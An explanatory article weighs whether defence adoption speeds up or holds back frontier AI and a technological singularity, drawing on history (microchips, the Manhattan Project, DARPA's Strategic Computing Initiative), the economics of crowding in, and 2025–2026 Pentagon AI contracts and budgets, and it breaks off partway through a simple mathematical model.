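# Military AI and the technological singularity: does defence adoption speed up or hold back frontier AI?

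## What is a technological singularity, and what do armed forces mean by the word?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve their own designs so quickly, or in such strange ways, that humans can no longer predict or direct what follows. Some writers expect it soon, while others doubt it will ever come. Armed forces are relevant because they buy AI, fund part of the research behind it and watch rival forces do the same. People disagree about whether this brings a singularity closer, delays it, or mainly changes who would be in control if it arrived.

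Some of the key terms are confusing because they have more than one meaning. Military writers also use "singularity" for an idea about the speed of combat. Since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, including fairly simple systems.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) presented in a Marine Corps University journal. Most AI in weapons is far from AGI or superintelligence. Zweibelson's example of "narrow" AI is a system that locates the source of a mortar round so that a battery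 can fire back within seconds. It does this better than any human but can't do any other task.

### The intelligence explosion

The argument behind the singularity comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

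Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He did not mean the paper as a warning, although that proviso now gets most of the attention. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 20 points on some ability scale, the next improves on the first by 10, the one after by 5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet the total gain stays below 40 points. An explosion also requires that the gains stay large from one round to the next and that the rounds do not get slower, which Good does not argue for in the passage that people quote.

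The word "singularity" got its present meaning from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who presented the idea at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) credits John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word, for the point at which ever faster technical change makes it impossible for human affairs as we know them to continue. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. Once such intelligence drives progress, he argued, progress will speed up and will include the creation of still more intelligent things on a still shorter timescale. Our models of the future will then stop working. He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

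An intelligence explosion differs from a singularity, although many writers use the terms interchangeably. An intelligence explosion is a period of ever faster AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The singularity is the point where people can no longer follow or steer that progress. An explosion that stopped early might never reach that point.

Vinge thought that large computer networks, biological improvements to the brain, and close partnerships between people and computers could also lead to the singularity. He called these partnerships "intelligence amplification" and thought they were a much easier route than pure AI. One of the projects he suggested was better decision support systems, which sort information and suggest actions to a human who formally decides. Armed forces now buy a great deal of this software. Under Vinge's broad definition, a headquarters full of it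 is a small step towards the singularity, though he was thinking of research tools and chess teams.

Vinge also argued that laws could not stop the singularity, because all advances in automation bring economic, military or even artistic advantages so compelling that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is an early form of the claim that military rivalry makes a singularity unavoidable. Vinge asserted it without giving an example of a ban that failed for this reason, and he did not ask whether armed forces always want the most advanced machine available.

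### Doubts, and where self-improvement stands

The main sceptical argument is against the premise that Good left out. Researchers in any field tend to make the easier discoveries first, so the same effort yields less as the field matures. Progress is also limited by the stages that nobody can speed up. For AI, those might be chip manufacturing, electricity supply, or experiments that take weeks to run. If so, AI systems doing research would speed up the field for a while, then meet the obstacles that slow human researchers. A sceptic of this sort can accept that AI will become much better than it is today, but rejects the idea of runaway improvement.

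Vinge took seriously the possibility that he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, participants largely agreed that a mind does not need a biological brain, but they disagreed widely about how much computing power a brain has. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, progress in hardware would level off, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Computers would be very powerful, but they would never get good enough at designing machines to start the loop of self-improvement that Good described.

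AI's contribution to AI research is therefore the thing to watch. By late 2026, frontier AI laboratories had begun to publish their own measures of the share of their research that AI systems lead. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had found no sustained doubling in the pace of research.

AI's share of the work is different from its effect on the pace of the work. If AI did half of a project's work instantly and humans did the rest at their old speed, the project would go twice as fast. With any smaller share, or any realistic delay, the pace would less than double. AI could therefore be doing much of a laboratory's research without doubling its pace, so Anthropic's finding does not show that AI contributes little. A single doubling would not confirm Good's argument either, because his argument requires each gain in pace to help produce the next. A single jump that then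 flattened out would be an ordinary, if very large, improvement in productivity. The laboratories are also measuring themselves and have a commercial interest in the answer.

### The battlefield singularity and hyperwar

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a November 2017 study for the Washington think tank CNAS, drew on Chinese-language sources and found that some thinkers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expected a "singularity" on the battlefield. They meant the point at which human thinking can no longer keep pace with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. This does not require a machine that improves itself, or even a very intelligent one. Kania uses "AI" to mean narrow AI throughout.

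She was careful not to attribute this view to the PLA as a whole. The PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy at the time, and she thought its technical and command officers probably disagreed with one another. The sources did show a widespread expectation that warfare would move from an "informatized" stage, in which networks and data matter most, to an "intelligentized" one, in which AI matters most. She also suggested that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take humans out of decisions, but this is conjecture, and she thought it likely that Chinese officers worry about keeping control of their systems too.

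Later work shows that the theme persisted. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 articles that Chinese party, government and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. They describe the PLA as working out a concept of "intelligent warfare", in which AI and autonomous systems dominate the battlefield. The survey is good evidence of what Chinese military authors were writing about, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA has built or what its commanders would let a machine do.

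Nearly the same idea was called "hyperwar" that same year by two Americans, John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) recounts scenes from their article "On Hyperwar", in which swarms of autonomous weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks find weak points and act on them in real time without waiting for a human decision. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, describe hyperwar more abstractly as conflict so automated that the gap between decision and action collapses and humans have little control over most decisions. This still leaves some decisions to people, as does Husain and Allen's article for the Indian magazine *Force*, which describes minimising human decisions in "the vast majority" of the processes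 of war.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that senior US officers want to keep humans in the loop, partly from a healthy scepticism about AI. But he said commanders may still give machines more control, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to an enemy whose machines decide faster, even if they decide worse. In his view, what works in battle will determine how armed forces change, and he expects the shift to take decades.

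It has already happened in one small area of warfare, air and missile defence. Since at least the 1980s, countries have had defences with an automated mode. The crew of a US warship can switch this mode on when missiles may arrive from several directions with too little time for anyone to judge each one. The system then detects the threats and shoots them down. Humans have no part in the individual shots because they could not keep up. Forces have seldom used these modes in combat, and there have been accidents. In 2003, US Patriot batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents.

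None of that required intelligence in Good's sense. A defence computer of the 1980s could not design a better one, and it could do little besides track and shoot. Scharre's battlefield singularity is the same arrangement on a far larger scale, with thousands of drones on each side and commanders who, like coaches on the sidelines, can change the general plan but are too slow to intervene in the play. Better AI would make it easier to build, but no stage requires superintelligence.

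Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, which would think in ways that we cannot. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. The air-defence computer falls short of even weak superhumanity, because it is fast but has no general mind. The fears and hopes of PLA writers and the hyperwar authors are mostly about speed.

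An intelligence explosion could also happen in a few data centres without a battlefield singularity, while humans still fired every weapon. A defence ministry's heavy spending on drone swarms is a sign of a coming battlefield singularity, but it may well do very little to help anyone build more general AI, because a drone needs a small, fast and dependable program.

### "Super intelligence" by executive order

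On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in letters, reports and policy documents. He had already been using the new name, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had pointed out a week before the order that it was an existing term of art.

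The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal* (2026) gives that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that better reflects what current systems can do. The existing definition applies until Congress or the president acts on such a proposal.

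Trump hoped the term "super intelligence" would improve the public image of a technology that many American voters had come to dislike. In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

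The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (established in December 2021) the Super Intelligence Office. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's programmes and contracts continue as before, including support for the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for command and intelligence. Under Marine Corps guidance from October, the rules on security, buying and responsible use likewise do not change with the name.

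Neither renaming marks a technical threshold, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. She adds that researchers and companies normally reserve "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human-level general intelligence. The one practical change she found is that the office's redesigned website names only its head and his deputy, while earlier versions also named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven.

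The new usage makes official documents easy to misread. For example, The Vanguard USA reports that the US Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts to help lay out the systems inside a future attack submarine. This is a request for design software. The number of mentions of "super intelligence" in defence papers after September 2026 is therefore not a meaningful measure of how close the singularity is.

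### How defence could matter

Armed forces could be connected to the technological singularity in a few ways, most obviously through money. Military buyers could pay for research, chips or finished models that the laboratories would otherwise lack. The size of a budget line is weak evidence of such spending by itself. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2026 had, for the first time, a dedicated line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion. That line covers aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and underwater systems along with their software, and only $200 million of it was earmarked specifically for AI and automation.

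Rivalry could speed up frontier AI even where defence spending on it is small. Kania found that the PLA feared a "generational gap" between its own capabilities and those of the US military, and American officials have their own fears about China. A government with such fears may approve data centres with little scrutiny or be lenient on safety rules, and a laboratory may cite the same fears to argue for moving faster. This is a modern version of Vinge's argument about bans, and it depends on governments believing that the lead is worth having.

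A state might also take over the work, or pool the efforts of several companies under its own direction. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In the order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in scientific research, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's (Federal Register, 2025), though the mission is a platform for scientists and has no stated aim of building superintelligence. A state project that did have that aim might move faster than private laboratories, or secrecy and procurement rules might slow down its scarce researchers. Either way, the state would control the result instead of a private company.

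A government that comes to regard frontier AI as a weapon can slow its development. It has reasons to classify research, limit chip exports or decide which companies may supply its forces. These restrictions can slow a rival, but they can also slow the country that imposes them by cutting its laboratories off from customers, foreign researchers and each other's results.

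## Did military demand speed up earlier technologies?

People who expect defence spending to speed up AI usually cite earlier technologies. The US government bought nearly all of the first microchips, largely for missiles and spacecraft, and the Manhattan Project took only a few years. A less famous but more relevant precedent is the Pentagon's failed attempt to build intelligent machines in the 1980s, which cost about a billion dollars.

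### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or microchip, combines many electronic components in one piece of semiconductor. Before it existed, manufacturers had to connect separate transistors. Each transistor was fairly reliable by 1960, but a large system had so many transistors and connections that something was often broken. Armed forces cared a great deal about such failures, and they also wanted small, light parts for missiles.

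The US military paid for little of the invention of the integrated circuit. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper that relies heavily on work by the economist Richard Levin, describes how each US service ran its own miniaturisation programme in the 1950s. The Army's programme alone cost $26 million between 1957 and 1963. The integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working one in the summer of 1958 without government funding, though he knew of the government's interest. In July 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild filed a patent for a version that factories could mass-produce.

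The US government contributed mainly by buying integrated circuits when almost nobody else would. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes the early chips as slow, able to replace only a handful of components each, and many times more expensive than separate transistors. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

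Slomovic reproduces sales figures that the economist John Tilton compiled for the following years. Tilton's figures for government purchases up to 1964 are estimates. They cover all federal buyers, including NASA and the Central Intelligence Agency, so the military's share was smaller than the table suggests. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Year | Federal share of sales | Total sales ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | All other buyers ($ million) |
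|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 79 | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 148 | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 228 | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 312 | 115 | 197 |

Federal purchases rose every year. Their share fell only because other buyers arrived, and by 1967 those buyers were spending more than the government.

Prices fell steeply over the same period, though the evidence for the exact figures is poor. An unsigned passage in an online forum thread, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, gives the price of an Apollo chip as $1,000 in the first order, $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969. The same passage gives the government's share of the 1963 market as 85%, which conflicts with Tilton's 94%, so its numbers should be treated with caution. A price of about a dollar is believable, however, because Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit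 Industry* (1965) gives the price of a simple Fairchild chip as 99 cents.

Government orders helped bring prices down because chip makers learn by producing. A new production line turns out many faulty circuits, and the proportion of good ones rises as engineers find out what goes wrong. A customer who places large orders at high prices pays for this learning. Slomovic adds that the government told firms in detail how the parts performed and paid them as the work progressed, which gave them cash and reduced their risk. The government also wanted a second supplier for its parts, so know-how spread from one company to another.

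The website History of Computer Communications calls government support essential to the market's "lift-off", but Slomovic is more doubtful. She argues that telephone networks would probably have adopted transistors anyway, and that computers would eventually have become so large that they needed integrated circuits. She suggests that government intervention may, at best, have produced the industry a few years early. Nobody can check this directly, but private buyers appeared so quickly after 1964 that a delay of decades without government support is hard to believe.

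The government's influence did not last. Between 1973 and 1977 the government bought only 6 to 12% of US semiconductors by value. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, came out of work for a calculator company. By 1979 the Pentagon was having such trouble getting advanced chips to its specifications that it started a special programme. The programme's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because they feared security rules would stop them selling the results commercially.

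### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb had no civilian market, so the state had to pay for everything. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that a chain reaction might release enormous energy. The US Army took over the work in 1942, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. By then the project had cost about $2 billion. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

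The Manhattan Project's leaders did not know which way of producing bomb material would work, but they had enough military funding to try several at full scale at the same time. They built plants for different methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. A private company would have struggled to justify so many expensive plants when some might prove useless. In 1944 scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory found that their simpler bomb design would not work with plutonium. The laboratory reorganised around a much harder design and tested it successfully the following summer.

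This was possible because the basic physics came first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists working in Britain, estimated that a bomb might need kilograms of the right kind of uranium, instead of the tons that others had assumed. Producing it was extremely difficult, but the engineers knew what they had to make and roughly why it would explode. The same $2 billion would not have bought a bomb in 1930, two years before the neutron was discovered.

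The Manhattan Project is also an unusual case, even for the Second World War. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to copy the American wartime model usually cite it, although atomic fission was one of dozens of programmes in a much broader effort. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) started and managed that effort, which also produced medical treatments. They think parts of the OSRD's approach are still useful in a crisis, but warn against generalising from the war. Anyone who proposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would need to show that AI researchers already have something comparable to the physics of 1940.

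### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, tried to produce machine intelligence before anyone had that kind of understanding. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe this effort, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993. According to DARPA's own accounts, which Roland obtained through a freedom-of-information request, it cost $1,000,417,775.68 on top of the agency's usual spending on computing research. DARPA commissioned the history, but the contract ended early and the historians never got full access to the agency's records.

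Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, pictured it as a pyramid with shared facilities for researchers at the bottom, followed by better chips, new kinds of computer, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. He wanted to build this base first and then see which uses it made possible, but his boss, Robert Cooper, needed to promise Congress and the armed services something more concrete. According to Good Science Project, the engineer Clinton Kelly helped choose applications that seemed feasible with Kahn's technology and would interest the services.

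*Computer technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes three military goals: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" to assist in the cockpit for the Air Force, and a battle management system for the Navy. Cooper expected these goals to advance the research.

Only battle management succeeded, giving the Navy two programs that did useful planning and analysis. DARPA cancelled both the pilot's associate, which had produced some working components, and the autonomous vehicle. A related line of experimental vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University continued and became far more capable than anything that existed in 1983, but none could do what DARPA had promised.

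The software was the main problem. DARPA had relied heavily on "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Researchers could build one for a particular job, but not a general version that combined all the necessary kinds of reasoning and worked across many jobs. In computer vision, the hardware could process millions of points in an image, but nobody found a reliable way to turn them into an understanding of the scene. The Army wanted a vehicle that could drive itself, which was impossible without that understanding.

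The hardware did much better. DARPA's support helped prove that computers with very large numbers of processors working in parallel were practical. But programmers found these machines very hard to use, and most AI problems of the time involved steps that had to happen in order. By the end, DARPA had stopped aiming for machine intelligence and was pursuing fast computing for its own sake.

Poor management also contributed. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long, and budget cuts disrupted the work in 1986 and 1987. But they do not believe that better management would have saved the original plan. Managers can coordinate a project like Apollo when all its components exist or are within reach, but Strategic Computing depended on components that researchers still had to invent. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, similarly suggests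 that many of the goals were premature.

Military demand was more useful where the technology was nearly ready. By late 1989 the Sphinx speech recognition system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. In 1990 the US military used DART, a planning tool from the programme, to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme, but they do not show how anyone calculated this.

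The programme also shows that a large buyer can favour the wrong method. Roland and Shiman mention a "new connectionism", which modelled computing on the connections between brain cells. It influenced the programme but lost prominence before the programme ended. Today's frontier models are artificial neural networks, which belong to that tradition, and expert systems contribute little to them. DARPA's enthusiasm for parallel computing proved more justified, since frontier AI depends on it, but the chips that made modern neural networks practical came largely from companies that made graphics cards for video games.

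### Does defence research displace civilian research?

A few famous cases cannot show what military research spending usually does. There is a good argument that such spending holds civilian technology back. Skilled researchers take years to train, so if a defence contractor hires a hundred of them this year, most must come from other projects. The extra money may then raise salaries without producing much more research. Economists say public spending "crowds out" private research when it reduces it, and "crowds in" private research when it leads companies to spend more of their own money.

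It is difficult to tell whether government funding causes private research spending to rise, because governments often fund industries that are already doing well and both may be responding to the same opportunity. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tried to separate cause from coincidence using data on industries in the wealthy countries of the OECD and on individual firms in France. They tested whether private research spending rose after government funding did, using predicted changes in each industry's defence research funding, as they explain in the published version (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025). The method assumes that defence research budgets depend more on wars and politics, as with the increases after 2001, than on an industry's commercial prospects.

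They found that a 10% rise in government-financed research led, on average, to a further 5 to 6% rise in privately funded research in the same industry or firm, an effect known as crowding in. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, reported a lower figure of 4.3% from a November 2019 draft, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

These percentages can represent a lot of money because companies pay for most research. If the government spends $10 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $20 billion, a 10% increase in government funding is $1 billion. The estimate implies that companies would then add $1 billion to $1.2 billion of their own.

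However, this estimate can't simply be applied to frontier AI. Suppose the government funds $100 million of an industry's research and companies fund $100 billion. If the government increased its funding by 10%, or $10 million, the estimate would imply a 5% rise in private funding, or $5 billion. An effect that large is implausible. The estimate is an average across industries with varying levels of public funding, so it is a poor guide to an industry where private funding is vastly larger.

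The results also leave open whether military demand draws scarce researchers away from other work. Moretti and colleagues found that the extra private research raised productivity, which is evidence against the strongest version of crowding out, in which companies only pay the same people more. But the main result concerns spending within the same industry or firm. If an aerospace company expanded by hiring engineers from medical device makers, its own research would grow while theirs shrank. The shortage could be worse at a frontier AI laboratory, because relatively few people have experience of training the largest models.

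The study also found that government-funded research in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad. A defence ministry may therefore speed up a technology abroad as well as at home, and gain a smaller lead than it hoped.

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention funded by the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. They found that the funding helped create clusters of technology companies and research across the United States, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They attribute this mainly to the benefits firms and skilled people get from being near each other. This is strong evidence that urgent state spending can build up an industry. But growth in a favoured place may partly come from people and companies that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so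 local gains cannot be added up to give the national effect. The benefits also took decades to develop, while many forecasts of an intelligence explosion concern the next few years.

Defence research could still be a poor way to help civilians if its results stayed inside the military. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* tested this using patents held by organisations that serve defence, and found that military technologies spread at the same rate as civilian ones, contradicting most earlier scholarship. The comparison leaves out inventions that governments keep secret and out of the patent record.

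### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Military demand made the most difference when there was almost no civilian market. In 1963 private customers bought only about $1 million of integrated circuits, so government orders could transform the industry. By contrast, companies and consumers already pay for frontier AI, and investors fund new models in the hope of attracting more customers. An army that buys access to such a model is one customer among many, much as the Pentagon was in the chip market of the 1970s.

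A known technical route also mattered, and frontier AI has only part of one. Developers have repeatedly made models more capable by using more compute, more data and better training methods. If that continues, extra money can buy progress roughly as orders for Minuteman chips did. Nobody has shown that the same route leads to superintelligence or to the runaway self-improvement that Good imagined. If those require an idea researchers do not yet have, a military programme to reach them could repeat DARPA's experience with computer vision.

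Finally, the early buyers of chips and bombs tolerated very high prices. The Air Force was valuable to chip makers in 1962 because so few other customers would pay those prices. Defence ministries can still pay high prices, but private investors have also been willing to fund expensive AI models long before they make a profit. To be as valuable to frontier AI laboratories, a defence ministry would have to spend enough to change what they can build, or pay for something that private investors refuse to fund.

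All three conditions may hold for some AI products, such as a missile-tracking program that must run on a small, radiation-resistant chip. Civilians have little use for such a program, engineers know broadly how to build it, and an air force might pay almost anything for it. Military demand could considerably speed up its development without speeding up general-purpose AI much.

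## How much frontier AI do armed forces buy, and would more money speed it up?

The US military is a growing customer of the frontier AI laboratories, but it pays them too little to change what they can build. Its budget for AI and autonomy is far larger, but most of that money is for drones, command software and computing infrastructure. Only the infrastructure plan, at $46 billion, might be large enough to affect the pace of frontier AI. The Pentagon requested that money assuming Congress would pass a special bill to provide it.

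### Contracts and users

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, then called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million on each contract (CDAO, 2025), but it may spend much less. Bowden (2025) reports in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that the contracts last two years, so each laboratory could earn at most about $100 million a year on average.

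Most Pentagon staff who use frontier AI at work do so through GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026.

GenAI.mil grew quickly, though some of the reported user numbers are misleading. It had 800,000 unique users by 9 January, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In June, Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) gives the same number without the word "daily", which is more believable. Later that month, CDAO counted just over 1.6 million people who had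 ever used the platform and said they had written "tens of millions" of prompts in its first six months. Even 90 million prompts would average only 56 per person, or about two a week.

Regular use may have risen since then. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a September figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer that is higher than the total for the first six months.

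Even if all of the Pentagon's 3 million people used a chatbot, AI laboratories would not earn much by their standards. At $20 a month per person, a common consumer price, the Pentagon would spend $720 million a year, which several companies would share.

In May 2026 the Pentagon also made agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic, which had won one of the 2025 contracts, is not on the list. Some of the seven mainly supply chips or cloud computing. The agreements let people who handle secret material use AI for intelligence, warfare and administration, but the companies were already making these models and chips for other customers.

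### New models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, issued a strategy to make the US military "AI-first". The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* describes the strategy's seven main projects. They include GenAI.mil; Swarm Forge, where combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI; and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for planning and managing battles. Hegseth also ordered more computing infrastructure, faster hiring of AI specialists and wider access to military data.

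Hegseth wanted suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for purchases. The Pentagon has usually been much slower. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on its cloud for top-secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*. Sean Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, thinks the 30-day target is incompatible with current procedures. His paper *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) examined three services and found that security approval for new software routinely takes three to six months or longer in all of them. Hegseth set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules not required by law, but Courtney points out that it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have arisen.

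The 30-day rule could get new models to soldiers much sooner, but it can't do much to speed up their development, because the 30 days start only when a laboratory has released a model to the public. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the aim was to bring in models in which companies had already invested hundreds of billions of dollars. Forecast International contrasts this with GPS, which came largely out of military research. The rule might even slow the laboratories a little, if engineers who could be working on the next model have to prepare a secure version of the last one.

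### What the AI budget pays for

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. It lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems separately. The main items are:

| Item in the fiscal 2027 request | $ billion |
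|---|---|
| "Sovereign AI Arsenal", mainly computing infrastructure | 46.0 |
| Putting military and commercial AI into equipment and daily work | 6.8 |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network, both for command | 2.3 |
| AI research and development | 2.2 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 |

The spending in the last row is mostly irrelevant to frontier AI, because drones run on small programs. Breaking Defense (2026) reported plans to spend nearly $55 billion through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which looks for promising drones and helps to integrate them. This is probably much of the same money as in the last row. Officials also told DefenseScoop (2026) that $70 billion for drones and defences against them would all go into existing systems and technologies.

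The two headings for 2027 total $112.5 billion, more than eight times the $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in the fiscal 2026 request. The two figures are hard to compare, however, because the 2027 total also covers command networks and the AI Arsenal.

The AI Arsenal was the least certain part of the request. Its $46.0 billion, to be spent over several years, was all to come from a "reconciliation" bill, a budget law that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Without that bill, $12.5 billion would remain for AI and joint command. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found that the procurement line for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" had received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, so this would be a new kind of spending for the Pentagon.

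### Military and commercial money

OpenAI's annual revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. A $200 million contract over two years averages $100 million a year, or at most 0.5% of OpenAI's run rate. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that the run rate had passed $40 billion, which halves the share. The same contract would matter more to a laboratory with lower sales, such as xAI, but it would still pay for only part of the work, because laboratories also raise large sums from investors.

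Spending on data centres is larger still. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending that year. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but AI is the main reason the total has grown. The Pentagon's $2.2 billion for AI research is 0.3% of that sum. The $46 billion AI Arsenal would be about 6% if the Pentagon spent it all in one year, and less if it spread the money over several.

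Six percent is enough to take seriously, but the effect on frontier AI depends on what the Pentagon does with the computers. Computers that run finished models for soldiers and analysts add nothing directly to the training of new ones. When chip makers are selling everything they can produce, a Pentagon order for 100,000 chips also leaves 100,000 fewer for other buyers, including the laboratories, which could slow frontier AI slightly. The order would speed up frontier AI only if it led manufacturers to build more capacity, or if the Pentagon let the laboratories train new models on its machines.

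Loans may be a better way to increase supply. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $20 billion for the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies that matter for defence. This money would cover the loans' expected cost to the government, not the loans themselves, and the office has authority to lend up to $200 billion. That is far more than the Pentagon pays for AI models, and new power equipment or chip plants could remove a real obstacle to frontier AI. However, the office lends across the defence industry. The request's microelectronics examples are secure packaging, high-power devices and radiation-hardened chips. Frontier AI does not depend mainly on any of these, except perhaps packaging if it is the advanced kind.

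### An illustration of what extra money does

A small mathematical model helps to separate the effect of money from the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let A be the capability of the best AI systems and E the total research effort up to now, and suppose that

A = E^r

The number r measures how well research pays off. If r is 1.2, doubling the total effort multiplies capability by about 2.3. If r is 0.8, it multiplies capability by about 1.7. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, so that effort builds up in proportion to their capability:

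dE/dt = mA

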